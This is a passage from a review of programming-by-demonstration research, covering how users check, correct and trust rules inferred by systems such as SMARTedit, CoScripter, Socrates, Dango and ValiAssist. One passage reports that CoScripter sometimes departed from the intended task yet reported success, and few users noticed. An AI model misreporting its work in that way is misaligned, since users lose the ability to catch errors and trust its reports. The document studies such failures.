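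SMARTedit's probabilities can mislead users because they apply to the action, not the rule. When the task is to delete comments from a web page, SMARTedit predicts the position of the third comment with 100% probability. It may still be considering four rules, which search for "<", "<!", "<!-" and "<!--". All four lead to the same place if the next "<" begins a comment, but if a formatting tag such as "<b>" comes first, the "<" search will stop there instead. Lau and colleagues explain that 100% means that all the remaining rules produce the same result, but a user could easily take it to mean that SMARTedit has understood the task.

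This matters because the user decides when to stop checking. In the walk-through *The SMARTedit user interface*, a user who is confident in the program presses "Run program", and SMARTedit then deletes all the remaining comments without further approval.

### Hints and proposed guesses

An agent may also need information that the demonstration does not contain. *The Turvy Experience* describes how Maulsby simulated an agent called Turvy in 1990 to study how people might provide this information. A researcher hidden behind a screen played Turvy, following rules about what it could infer and which words it could understand. Participants taught it to reformat a bibliography through demonstrations and spoken hints. Turvy had no concept of an author or a date, so it had to learn patterns such as "word before the first colon".

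The first time Turvy used a pattern, it described the pattern aloud and asked for approval. In one session, a participant created a heading from an author's surname and typed "88", the last two digits of the publication year. Turvy's spoken proposal to type "88" again for the next entry showed her that it had generalised wrongly. She said no, explained that she wanted the last two digits at the end, and selected them. Turvy then suggested the rule "two digits before period at end of paragraph", which she accepted.

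Turvy's best way of asking for help was to propose a guess. Users almost always replied with the correct feature, even if Turvy had not mentioned it. A wrong guess can therefore be useful, perhaps because it shows the user what kind of answer the agent needs. Participants were often confused when Turvy instead asked what was different about a case. In the pilot, when Turvy pointed at details such as the colon after a surname and asked whether they were important, users thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake. Participants also adopted Turvy's vocabulary, gradually saying less about authors and titles and more about colons and italics.

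Four people took part in the pilot and eight in the main study: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. All eight said they would use Turvy if it were real. One pilot participant refused to work with it, believing that a user would have to anticipate every case, as in ordinary programming. Three of the eight spoke little while teaching, and they were more likely to have Turvy skip a difficult case than to explain it.

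Participants thought it would be foolhardy to leave Turvy unsupervised. But they did not notice that it stopped describing its actions after the first repetition, so their stated caution is weak evidence of how closely they would supervise a real agent. Maulsby warns that the person playing Turvy may have used more intelligence than they realised, which would make the results too optimistic. Participants knew a person was listening, and most said they would have spoken less if Turvy had been in another room.

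Gamut, McDaniel's system for making video games by demonstration, let users supply missing information by drawing it. As McDaniel points out, nothing about a chess bishop's appearance shows that it can only move diagonally. To show how a spaceship should move, a user could draw an arrow for its speed and direction, move the ship to the arrow's tip, and highlight the arrow's original position as a hint that the rule should involve the arrow. Guide objects like this arrow were visible while the user built the game and disappeared when it ran.

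Users corrected Gamut by giving more examples. They pressed "Do Something" to demonstrate behaviour that should occur and "Stop That" to mark behaviour that should not. If part of the program no longer ran in a new example, Gamut made that part conditional and tried to work out the condition. If it failed, it could ask the user to highlight the relevant objects.

Gamut's "Stop That" button lets users prohibit an action, which an ordinary recording cannot capture. An office user could press such a button when an agent files an 85-dollar taxi ride without approval. However, the user has to see the mistake first, and Gamut did not display the rule, where they might have spotted the mistake earlier. Myers and McDaniel report that user studies of Gamut showed a need for such a display, but they give no numbers.

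### How much the system should guess

Myers and McDaniel compare these systems with others that guess less. Topaz, a tool for automating work in a graphics editor, recorded the user's actions and had the user choose how to generalise each one. For example, a command could apply to the original object or to whatever the user selects later. Topaz made almost no guesses, so it rarely guessed wrong, but users had to work out how to get the result they wanted.

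Simple guessing rules, such as Peridot's, reduce this work. Users may eventually learn the rules and be able to predict what the software will infer. But a fixed set of rules applied to one example can produce only a limited range of behaviour. Gamut could learn more complex behaviour from several examples, but such systems are harder to build and can still be wrong. Myers and McDaniel also warn that once software shows a little intelligence, people may expect it to infer as much as a person would.

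Early system builders found no general way to show users what the software has inferred. Users need some representation of the program to check and change it, but if that representation is code, the people who can read it might not need to program by demonstration. Myers and McDaniel conclude that every such system needs good feedback, and that researchers still have to find out which forms of feedback work best and how much the software should guess.

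McDaniel argues that even with better inference, the user would still do the difficult conceptual work, because the software cannot infer how a behaviour should work if the user does not know. McDaniel therefore recommends letting users test every change immediately. Users who have to make several changes before running the program will struggle to tell which one caused a problem.

### Why users did not adopt the systems

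Tessa Lau's *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008), an IBM report that became an *AI Magazine* article in 2009, draws on feedback about three systems she helped develop. Developers rebuilt one of them, SMARTedit, as a word processor feature but never released it. According to users' feedback, the main barrier was poor usability.

SMARTedit displayed its inferred program as text, but in terms that came from the software's internal workings. Users complained about instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". They also thought that a summary such as "delete all hyperlinks" would be clearer than a list of small edits. Users wanted to change instructions directly, for example to set a different font size, but had to retrain SMARTedit with more examples. A mistake in a demonstration could also force them to start again.

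Sheepdog, the second system, learned how to configure Windows computers from recordings of experts. It stored each procedure as a statistical model that people could not read, so they could see what a procedure would do only by running it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might erase the client's hard disk. Lau argues that even 99% accuracy will not keep users' trust if the other 1% can be destructive. Correcting Sheepdog also required a new recording and retraining.

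The third system, CoScripter, automated tasks on websites and displayed each script as a list of steps in fairly ordinary English. Users could change a script by editing the text, which addressed the complaints about obscure notation and retraining. But the software sometimes misinterpreted a step, departed from the intended task and still reported that it had completed the script successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice.

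Some of the reasons Lau gives for the low adoption of these systems are unrelated to how they showed their inferences. SMARTedit was originally a separate text editor, and people did not think it was worth switching to it for a quick edit. Several CoScripter users said finding the right script took longer than doing the task by hand. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence against any particular way of displaying a rule.

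### Repairing one part

Like SMARTedit and Sheepdog, Peridot made small repairs difficult. Users could edit the drawing, but to change how a control responded to the mouse, they had to delete or replace the whole interaction. Myers considered this acceptable because each interaction took only a few seconds to define. In the later survey, Myers acknowledged that deleting and redoing would be inappropriate for complex procedures. The survey suggests replaying the demonstration and letting the user stop it to make a change, although the change might invalidate the remaining steps.

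Mistakes in demonstrations are common enough to make repair important. *Augmentation-Based Learning* (Oblinger, Castelli and Bergman, 2005) reports that every participant in an earlier user study failed to produce the demonstration the researchers wanted. Even an expert, included for comparison, failed in 30% of cases.

Oblinger and colleagues built DocWizards, which displays a procedure as a list of steps that the user can delete, copy or move. The original recording still contains any step the user deletes, so an ordinary learning algorithm may put the step back after the next demonstration. DocWizards gives priority to the user's edits by discarding its other candidate procedures after each edit and building only on the edited one.

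In one DocWizards example, a user wants to add a label to every project in a programming tool. The label is already on the first project, so the user removes it and adds it again, accidentally recording the removal. The user then deletes the removal steps and demonstrates the task on more projects. DocWizards correctly infers that it should repeat the task for every project and does not restore the deleted steps.

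DocWizards also let users choose from other candidate procedures, much like SMARTedit's "Try another guess" button. Oblinger and colleagues found that DocWizards users did this far less often than they edited manually. The researchers had not yet run a study of the learning algorithm itself, so their example shows that the method can work but not how much time or effort it saves.

### What the builders' reports can establish

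These reports are good evidence that particular breakdowns occur. A designer can learn from even a small sample that people may approve a prompt without thinking, misunderstand a highlighted colon or fail to notice that a script went wrong. The reports also include details that a success rate would leave out, such as Turvy's users responding to a wrong guess by giving the right answer.

We can't tell from these early reports how often the breakdowns happen. Three of Eager's seven users clicked the icon without checking its predictions. Even if those seven were a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 10% to 82%. Myers and McDaniel give no count of how many users habitually answered "yes" to Peridot's questions.

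The reports also can't show which interface is better. Peridot's users drew menus, Eager's worked in HyperCard, and Turvy's edited a bibliography while a hidden researcher responded to them. If Turvy's users caught more errors than Eager's, the cause could be the task, the participants or the researcher. Peridot's trials compared it with ordinary programming, and making a menu took 4 to 15 minutes with Peridot and 50 to 500 minutes with code. But a version of Peridot that asked no questions might have been just as fast.

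The trials also provide little evidence about how well users check a rule. Maulsby deliberately included bibliography entries that Turvy would get wrong, but to study the conversations that followed rather than to measure how many errors users caught. Most participants were new to the software, and their habits might have changed with experience. Cypher planned a field study to find out how often Eager's automation differed from what users intended, and whether regular users would still click the icon without checking.

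## Experiments on asking users questions

In later experiments, researchers tested whether asking users questions leads to better programs. They gave people similar tasks under different conditions and counted the errors. They also tested agents that ask nothing and rely on the examples users choose.

### The examples people choose

In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) had 39 people teach a computer six rules about lists of numbers. Twenty-five of the participants were computer science students, and 14 had no background in the subject. For each rule, participants read a description and wrote up to ten examples, each with an input and the correct output. They received no feedback and never saw what the computer learned.

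The researchers gave each person's examples to five program-learning systems, tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases and kept the best score. The baseline score was 50%.

| Rule | No computer science background | Computer science students |
|---|---|---|
| Find the last number | 89% | 93% |
| Count the numbers | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number to the end | 95% | 95% |
| Find the largest number | 96% | 79% |
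| Remove the first k numbers | 92% | 66% |
| Check whether the list is sorted | 85% | 74% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The averages also don't show that most people's examples led either to a perfect program or to one that scored only 50%. For the sorting rule, only three of the 39 participants gave examples that produced a perfect program.

One participant taught the sorting rule with four examples. They marked [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] as sorted, and [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] and [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] as unsorted. A system learned that a list is sorted if its second number is at least as large as its first. This rule fits all four examples, but it would also accept the unsorted list [1, 2, 0]. Another participant's sorted lists all began with 0 or 1, and a system learned that a list is sorted if its first number is less than 2.

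A postgraduate researcher who knew how the systems worked wrote a set of examples for each rule, and every set led to a perfect program. For finding the largest number, the researcher's set had three examples, while participants gave between six and seven on average, so a shortage of examples does not explain participants' failures. The researcher used longer lists with more varied numbers, which are less likely to share an accidental pattern. Even random lists did better than participants' lists when the systems had only two examples to learn from.

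Demonstrations on office receipts have the same weakness. If a user demonstrates on the first three taxi receipts of the week, all three may be for short rides with the same firm, in which case they give the agent little more information than one receipt would.

Some participants misunderstood the task. In 11 sets of examples, every example contained the same error, which suggests that the person was teaching a different rule. For instance, some people kept the first k numbers when the rule was to remove them. An agent cannot detect this from the examples, because they are consistent with each other. Removing the faulty examples raised some scores, but most were still well below 100%.

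Hocquette and colleagues used four older kinds of program-learning system and one small language model from 2024. A current language model would probably recognise the sorting rule from the four examples above, because sorting is so familiar. The choice of examples still matters for rules specific to a workplace.

### Telling users what is wrong with their examples

An agent could instead help users improve their own examples. *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (Lee, 2017) describes an online study of this approach, which Lee conducted with Casey Dugan and Benjamin Bederson. Participants filled in a table with a column for each example and a row for each step between the input and the output. The software then tried to infer one operation for each step.

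Lee's team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Of the 161 people who started, 137 finished the tutorials and 30 finished the five main tasks. More than half of those 30 had no programming knowledge. Lee sorted their mistakes into seven types and counted how many remained when the participant gave up on a task.

| Type of mistake | Example | Times found | Never fixed |
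|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Selecting words by length without a row for the lengths | 92 | 30 |
| Ambiguous examples | Examples that fit two different rules | 29 | 11 |
| Inconsistent or unsupported values | Writing "FTFT" without commas | 28 | 8 |
| Unnecessary step | A row that contains only the number 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Formula instead of a value | Writing "Input+1" | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong program overall | Steps that work but do the wrong arithmetic | 3 | 2 |
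| Empty column | An example left blank | 2 | 0 |

The counts in the table add up to 180, but the thesis reports 246 mistakes in total, so the proportions are approximate. Missing steps were by far the most common type. They resulted more from the limits of the software, which could infer only one simple operation at a time, than from users failing to make their intentions clear.

The ambiguous examples are closer to the problem with the receipts. In one task, the program had to keep the numbers that are not divisible by 4, and the starting example turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5. This example also fits the rule "keep numbers that are not divisible by 2". An example containing a 2 would separate the two rules, but eight participants were stuck here for several attempts, and three of them gave up.

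Lee compared two kinds of feedback. The basic version told participants only how many programs the software had found for each step. The detailed version also used their failed examples to guess what they were trying to do and suggest a fix, such as adding a row of true and false values before selecting items from a list. Participants completed about 45% of the main tasks with the basic feedback and 88% with the detailed feedback. The average number of attempts per task fell from about 16 to four.

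This is a large difference, but it comes from the 30 people who stayed to the end. Lee did not record what the others did before leaving. If the people who struggled with one version were more likely to quit, the comparison between those who remained would be misleading.

Lee's follow-up experiment with 133 people recorded the dropouts and did not confirm the benefit. Participants saw an explanation of the software's limits, an instruction for fixing the examples, both, or no detailed feedback. None of these versions had a significant effect on how far people got or how many tasks they completed. One possible reason is that everyone could now also choose from a list of matching programs when their examples were ambiguous. Lee also suggests that the screen may have contained too much information. The software showed 314 suggestions, counting each kind once per task, and participants clicked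 on only 115 of them to read more.

### Browsing programs or answering questions

Even with good feedback, users have to think of the missing example themselves. Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tested two ways to spare them this in a tool called FlashProg. One lets the user browse English descriptions of the programs that fit the examples and choose another if FlashProg's first choice is wrong. With the other, FlashProg searches the data the user plans to process for inputs on which the programs give different outputs, then asks the user what the output should be.

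For the receipts, the browsing version might list "file every taxi receipt under Travel" next to "file every receipt for less than 50 dollars under Travel". The questioning version would pick the 85-dollar receipt from the user's inbox and ask what to do with it. The user then judges one receipt rather than comparing two general rules.

Each version significantly reduced errors in the finished task, and Mayer and colleagues found no difference in completion time. Browsing and answering questions both take time, so users presumably saved a similar amount elsewhere, perhaps by spending less time looking for mistakes or inventing examples.

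Participants found both versions useful but slightly preferred being asked, because it made them more confident in the result. One likely explanation is that users who think the program is right have little reason to open a list of alternatives, and anyone who does open it has to notice that two similar descriptions would treat a particular case differently. A question brings that case to the user's attention and shows that the software is checking its guess.

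Users' greater confidence does not show that questions prevent more errors than browsing does. FlashProg also asks only about data the user already has, so the user may feel confident about a rule that will fail on next month's receipts.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

The form of a question affects how often people answer it correctly. In Barnaby and colleagues' user study, 18 computer science students answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates and questions from older tools, which require the user to give the correct output for a specific input.

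Each student worked on three of four kinds of task: reorganising tables, restructuring data in a nested text format called JSON, editing batches of photos, and searching for photos. For each kind, the student did one task with Socrates and one with an older tool. The researchers first explained what the program was supposed to do, showed an example and gave the student two minutes to ask questions. They then recorded how long the student took to answer each of the tool's questions and whether the answer was correct.

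| Kind of task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, writing the output | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, writing the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

Multiple choice lowered the overall error rate from 35.9% to 11.5%, a statistically significant difference. It was significantly faster only for tables, where the alternative was to type out a whole table.

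Many errors in written outputs had little to do with misunderstanding the rule. One student, asked to count the messages each address had sent and received, entered two received messages for an address that had three. In a photo search task, the correct answer was a bicycle in the background, slightly out of focus and partly hidden. One student selected nothing, and another selected two wrong objects. A written description of an imaginary photo avoids these problems because it lists the relevant details.

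The researchers analysed only the errors in written outputs, because a badly completed table shows where the user went wrong, while a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question gives no hint of why the user chose it.

The wording of the questions could also cause errors, because a language model translates each question from formal logic into English and no software checks the translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the logical statements are simple and use a small vocabulary, but a mistranslation could lead a user to pick the wrong answer even if they understood the question as written.

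### How errors add up over several questions

Socrates solved all 157 of its test tasks, but this depended on software that always answered its questions correctly. If a human user gave a single wrong answer, Socrates would discard the intended program.

In those tests, Socrates needed between four and six questions per task on average. Suppose a user answers four multiple-choice questions, gets each one right 88.5% of the time and makes mistakes independently. The chance that all four answers are right is 0.885⁴, or about 61%, so Socrates would lose the intended program in about two tasks out of five. If the user writes the outputs instead, with 64.1% accuracy, the chance falls to 0.641⁴, or about 17%. These are projections, because the user study scored individual answers, not the resulting programs.

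Mistakes may also cluster among a few people who find every question hard, in which case more users will answer all four without an error. At 88.5% accuracy on each question, the chance of four right answers could range from 54%, if nobody makes more than one mistake, to 88.5%, if the same people miss every question.

A tool with easier questions can lose some of its advantage by asking more of them. On JSON tasks, Socrates asked 5.6 questions on average, while the older tool from the user study asked 2.6. If users answered each kind of question as accurately as the students did, their chance of making no mistakes would be roughly 25% with Socrates and 20% with the older tool. The gap in overall success is larger, because the older tool found the right JSON program in only 62.7% of cases even with perfect answers, which reduces its overall chance to about 13%.

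An agent could guard against users' mistakes by asking each question three times in different forms and using the majority answer. If the mistakes were independent, this would raise the accuracy on each question from 88.5% to about 96%, and the chance of getting four questions right from 61% to 86%. But the user would have to give 12 answers instead of four, and accuracy would improve less if they repeated the same mistake.

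### Questions written by a language model

Socrates builds its questions by comparing candidate programs. Dango, the data-cleaning assistant, instead uses a language model to read the demonstration and ask about anything that seems unclear. If a user deletes a column from one table, Dango may ask whether to make the same change to a second table. If the user types that rows with "an excessive amount of missing values" should be removed, it asks how many missing values count as excessive. Every question has several options and an "Other" field for typing a different answer.

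*Dango* reports an experiment in which 38 university students each did three tasks, one with each of three versions of the tool. All versions accepted demonstrations and typed requests. The simplest version summarized the program it had written. Another explained the program step by step and let the user edit each step. The full version did the same and also asked questions before writing the program. Participants had ten minutes for each task.

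With the full version, participants finished in three and a half minutes on average, 32% faster than with the editable steps alone and 45% faster than with the summary. Of the participants who answered questions, 62% got a correct program on their first attempt, compared with 51% of those using the editable steps alone and 43% of those using the summary. The comparison of first attempts slightly favours the questions, because the 62% leaves out people whom Dango did not ask anything. The comparison of completion times does not have this problem.

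The full version of Dango made this difference with only 40 questions in total, about one per task. The questions helped most on the harder tasks, which involved conditions or several operations. On three easier tasks, completion times did not differ significantly between the versions.

Participants' confidence followed a different pattern from their success. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 5.31 with the summary, 6.18 with the editable steps, and 6.34 with both the editable steps and the questions. Most of the increase came with the editable steps, so participants were already quite confident with a version that gave a wrong program on the first attempt about half the time.

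The experiment is weaker evidence about whether users notice errors. When participants submitted an incorrect program, the experimenter counted it as a failed attempt and let them try again. All of them eventually succeeded with the two versions that had editable steps, but users at work would have no experimenter to reject a wrong program. The number of attempts does not measure how many errors participants would have caught on their own.

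Language models can also help choose which example to ask about. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible program is, then picks the inputs that should be most informative. On CodeARC, a benchmark in which the agent must work out a hidden program, the method was more accurate than a language-model agent working alone for most of the models tested. It improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The language model's poor estimates of which programs were likely limited the method's accuracy.

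People did not answer the questions in the CodeARC tests. The theoretical guarantees likewise count questions to an "oracle", which gives the correct output for any input. The method may reduce how many questions users must answer, but the CodeARC results do not measure how well people would answer them.

### When no option fits

To score the answers, the researchers in the Socrates study had to tell the students what each program should do. The 88.5% therefore measures how well people recognise a known rule among several alternatives. An office user has to recall their own rule, and may never have thought about the case in the question.

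In one scored error, a student had to turn a list of objects into a dictionary that matches each object's name to its ID number. One object had no ID. The intended program kept its name and recorded the ID as missing, but the student left the object out. This counted as an error because the researchers had already fixed the program's behaviour. In someone's own work, leaving the object out could be a reasonable choice, and the question might have prompted it.

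The options may also leave out what the user wants. When two of Dango's designers tried the tool on 24 further tasks, one answered 46 questions and the other 32. They judged about nine in ten of these questions helpful, but chose "Other" about a quarter of the time. They knew the tool well and could easily say what they wanted instead, whereas a less experienced user might settle for the closest option.

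For the 85-dollar taxi receipt, an agent might offer the options "Travel, no approval" and "leave alone". A user whose employer requires approval above 50 dollars needs a third option, "Travel, with approval". If they choose the first option because Travel is the right folder, the agent will treat the answer as permission to skip approval. An "Other" field lets the user state the missing condition, but the agent then has to interpret free text.

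Free text has its own problems. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) reports a study in which 20 participants could correct an inferred program in their own words. After their feedback, the program's completeness rose significantly, by 16.7% on average, but its correctness rose by 6.9%, which was not statistically significant. Participants still rated the program's decision flow as significantly more correct than before.

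Some of the revised programs got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true. When one participant ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", the language model processed this as an instruction and cut the program short. Multiple-choice questions prevent this kind of misunderstanding because each answer has a predefined meaning.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to people who don't program. All 18 students in the Socrates study had programming experience. About a third of Dango's participants had little or none, and they took about as long as the others on most tasks. On the hardest task, which involved running a statistical test and filtering the data according to the result, experienced programmers took just over two minutes on average and everyone else took nearly seven. These averages combine all three versions of Dango, so they do not isolate how well beginners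 answer questions.

In Hocquette and colleagues' experiment, people with no computer science background taught list rules at least as well as the computer science students. But they were writing examples of rules they had just read, and nobody asked them to predict what a program should do in an unfamiliar case. The 88.5% from the Socrates study provides little more than a guess at how accurately an office worker would answer questions about their own receipts.

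## Experiments on reading and editing inferred rules

A clarifying question tests a rule on one case. An agent can instead show the user the whole rule and let them edit it, as CoScripter did with its lists of steps. This spares the user a series of questions, but they have to work out alone which cases the rule will get wrong. Recent experiments measure how well people do this with rules in different formats, and how much it helps to see a rule applied to other cases.

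The most detailed evidence comes from *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for instructors who use a language model to draft feedback on students' faulty programs. Instructors have to check the drafts before students read them, and they often make the same kind of change many times. The tool treats each change as a demonstration and infers a rule that it can apply to feedback for the rest of the class.

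### From one edit to a when-then rule

Suppose a draft message to a student contains the complete corrected program, and the instructor deletes it so that the student has to find the answer. The edit shows what to change, but not when. The instructor may want to remove code from every message, only from messages that contain a full solution, or only when the student is close to solving the problem.

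Before designing ValiAssist, Tang and colleagues watched ten people with teaching experience review draft feedback on students' programs. In about 70% of 178 decisions, the reviewers used both the program and the draft. A ValiAssist rule therefore has a "when" part, which sets conditions on the program, the draft or both, and a "then" part, which gives the change. A condition can require a text to contain or lack something, follow a certain style or stay within a certain length. The change can add, remove, replace or revise text. In one example, when the student's code has "severe issues" and the feedback lacks the words "office hour", the rule adds an invitation to office hours. Ordinary code searches for the exact words, while a language model judges whether the issues are severe.

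To infer such a rule, ValiAssist first separates the instructor's edits by purpose, so that deleting a solution and softening the tone can lead to different rules. For each purpose, a language model writes several candidate rules, and the software keeps a varied selection. It then runs each candidate on the original draft. If the draft meets the candidate's conditions, the software makes the change and compares the result with the instructor's version:

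score = w · D + (1 − w) · S

D measures how much the candidate's word changes overlap with the instructor's, S measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and w sets the balance between them. Candidates that resemble rules the instructor has already accepted get a bonus. ValiAssist proposes the candidate with the highest score.

This trial run exposes candidates that make the wrong change, but not those that would make the right change in the wrong places. If the full solution is the only code in the draft, "remove full solutions" and "remove all code" produce the same text, and therefore the same D and S. Their results differ only on other drafts, such as one that explains an error with a single line of code.

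### Linking a rule to its evidence

Twelve instructors tried the first prototype, which already displayed when-then rules. Several could not trace a rule back to the edit that produced it, and one reported overthinking and feeling helpless. The prototype showed a rule's results only as coloured icons. One instructor took red as a reason to check again and green as a reason to pay less attention, although the icons came from the same software as the rule that needed checking.

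The later version links each label in a rule to the text behind it. If the instructor opens the rule about office hours, ValiAssist highlights the lines of code it counted as "severe issues" and the sentence the instructor added. The instructor can select other passages as examples of what the label should or should not cover.

After running a rule on the other drafts, ValiAssist shows which conditions each draft met and highlights the matching passages. It can also group similar passages from the whole class. In the researchers' own scenario, an instructor notices that the software does not count code in the middle of a sentence as a "code example" and adds some of these snippets as examples.

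ValiAssist also compares each new rule with the ones the instructor has accepted. It drops exact duplicates without notifying the instructor. If the instructor tries to accept a rule that conflicts with an earlier one or refines it, a dialog shows the earlier rule and explains the problem. For instance, "replace the code example with pseudocode" triggers a warning if the instructor has already accepted "remove code examples".

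*TellOnce* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding agents. Its software turns a user's correction into a rule with conditions and exceptions, then reconciles that rule with existing ones. Where possible, it also adds an automatic check on what the agent does. If the scope of the correction remains unclear, the software does not activate a rule.

### Repairing rules with seeded faults

Tang and colleagues tested the later version with 16 people who had programming and teaching experience. Each person used ValiAssist with one set of student programs and a baseline tool with another. With the baseline, they described their rules to an AI assistant in plain language and refined the wording. The baseline also applied the rules to other drafts and highlighted relevant passages, but it did not infer rules from edits or link passages to separate conditions.

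With each tool, participants spent ten minutes writing rules from five drafts and ten minutes applying them to 35 drafts. They then received two rules with deliberate faults and had four minutes to repair each one. Each faulty rule came with four drafts, including some that it wrongly matched or missed. Participants could change the rule, add examples and run the rule again.

The researchers tested the repaired rules on 16 cases for each set of programs. Rules repaired with ValiAssist handled 77% of the cases correctly, compared with 32% for the baseline. The baseline did worse than guessing, which would get about half of such yes-or-no cases right, probably because the researchers chose cases the faulty rules got wrong and many of the faults survived.

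The 16 cases appear to include the eight drafts that participants had seen during the repair, so the score does not depend only on new cases. Participants also knew that the rules were faulty and had examples of the errors. The result is strong evidence that ValiAssist helps people repair a known fault, but the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed the fault in ordinary work.

Participants' confidence differed much less between conditions than their success did. On a seven-point scale, their confidence that they could fix a rule's problems averaged 5.19 with ValiAssist and 4.06 with the baseline. The baseline average was near the middle of the scale, even though the rules participants repaired with the baseline failed on two cases out of three.

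The researchers also checked drafts that instructors had approved while applying their own rules. They sampled up to three drafts per person from each tool, 88 in total, and assessed how many of the instructor's rules each draft followed, without knowing which tool had produced it. On average, drafts followed 91% of the rules with ValiAssist and 57% with the baseline. One participant wrote five rules with the baseline, never returned to them and kept accepting changes that violated most of them.

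This measure reflects consistency rather than good teaching, so an instructor who accepts an overly broad rule and then approves drafts that follow it gets a perfect score. Participants did check more actively with ValiAssist. While applying their rules, they changed them 2.75 times on average, compared with 0.44 times with the baseline. They ran the rules 49 times in total, compared with 26, and looked through about six proposed changes after each run, compared with ten. They approved a similar number of the 35 drafts with both tools, about nine and eight.

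### Why a rule can read well and run badly

In a separate technical test, two of the researchers edited 40 drafts and wrote down the intention behind each edit. ValiAssist inferred a rule from each edit, and the researchers rated the rules 4.34 out of 5 for clarity and 4.17 for correctness. They then ran each rule on six other drafts to see whether it matched the drafts the intention covered. The rules were right in only 68% of the 240 cases.

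For comparison, the researchers gave a language model their own written intentions and had it judge the same 240 cases. It was right in 65%. The published rates imply roughly the following counts:

| Case | Rule inferred by ValiAssist | Researcher's own intention in plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the change, and the rule matched | 89 | 128 |
| Needed the change, but the rule missed it | 40 | 1 |
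| Did not need the change, but the rule matched | 35 | 82 |
| Did not need the change, and the rule left it alone | 76 | 29 |

The plain-language version matched almost everything, including about three-quarters of the drafts it should have left alone. It started from the true intention, so its errors came from the language model misapplying the rule, not from bad inference.

Much of the trouble comes from labels that seem clear until someone applies them. An instructor who reads "severe issues" might think of a program with no sensible plan, while the language model may count any program that crashes, even if the only mistake is a missing colon. The wording fits both meanings. The risk grows with the number of labels in a rule. If the model judges each of two labels correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right in about 72% of cases.

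Verbs and tenses can cause similar confusion. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a small study in Italian, suggests that the wording of a rule's trigger affects whether novices understand how it will run. It recommends distinguishing events, which happen at a moment, from states, which last. An office user who approves "when a receipt is unpaid, send a reminder" may expect one reminder and get one every day.

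Running a rule twice would not expose most of these errors. Tang and colleagues ran ten of the rules three times on the same drafts, and the results largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). This suggests that the model usually repeats a misreading when the rule is rerun.

ValiAssist was much better at learning what to change than when to change it. The researchers rated its changes 4.73 out of 5 on 44 drafts that its rules had correctly matched. One edit evidently conveys the action better than the conditions for it, just as one filed receipt shows the folder but not which other receipts belong there. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models probably apply labels such as "severe" more accurately, but they would still need to learn what the particular instructor means by the word.

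### Reading a rule and editing it

People also misjudge rules without vague labels. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a robot team in a game of capture the flag. The rules specified exactly where the robots had to be and when. Participants saw a map and a rule, and decided whether every plan that followed the rule would win. If not, they had to say whether the rule allowed a losing plan or was impossible to follow. They could not run the rule or change it.

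Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50%. Participants judged more than half of the valid rules correctly, but fewer than half of the rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones a user most needs to catch. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They made these errors even though they were paid for each correct answer.

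Siu and colleagues showed the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees, and found no significant difference between the formats. Translating a formula into English makes the words familiar, but the reader still has to imagine all the plans that the rule permits. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that described such formal rules as understandable to people, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

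Editing may help people understand a rule by making them work through it. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 students and an AI model that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. All participants saw the model's reasoning as a decision tree, but one group could only read it. The others could edit the tree, and some had software that suggested improvements. Participants then predicted what the model would decide in 20 cases for each topic.

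With the tree in view, people who could only read it correctly predicted 62–77% of the model's decisions, depending on the topic, while those who could edit it predicted 88–94%. With the tree hidden, the readers predicted 61–67% and the editors 81–89%. Both groups used the same tree format, so the format cannot explain the gap. But editing also changed the model. Participants had received guidelines for each topic, and the editors made the tree resemble them, so the model increasingly decided as the editors themselves would have. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the editors predicted better because they understood the model better or because its decisions had become closer to their own.

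However, editing lowered the model's accuracy on the kind of data it originally learned from. Accuracy was 79% without editing, 60% after people edited the tree on their own, and 70% when software helped them. Whether this matters depends on the task. The user's intent is the right standard for filing receipts under an employer's approval limit, but a model of heart disease also has to fit the patients.

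### Replays of football tactics

A user who struggles to imagine what a rule permits can watch it run. The earlier finding that free-text feedback made programs more complete, but not significantly more correct, comes from a football study, *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 20 competitive players taught tactics in mixed reality, using a headset that adds virtual teammates and opponents to a real field. The players moved around the field and explained their decisions aloud. A model used two such demonstrations to write a program for a virtual player.

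The system displayed the program as a diagram and as a narrated replay. The diagram showed actions as boxes and conditions as arrows between them. In the replay, the virtual player carried out the tactic and gave reasons for its actions, such as a clear lane to the goal. Participants could comment on parts of the diagram, or pause the replay and mark a place on the field. Most gave one round of feedback, and nobody gave more than two.

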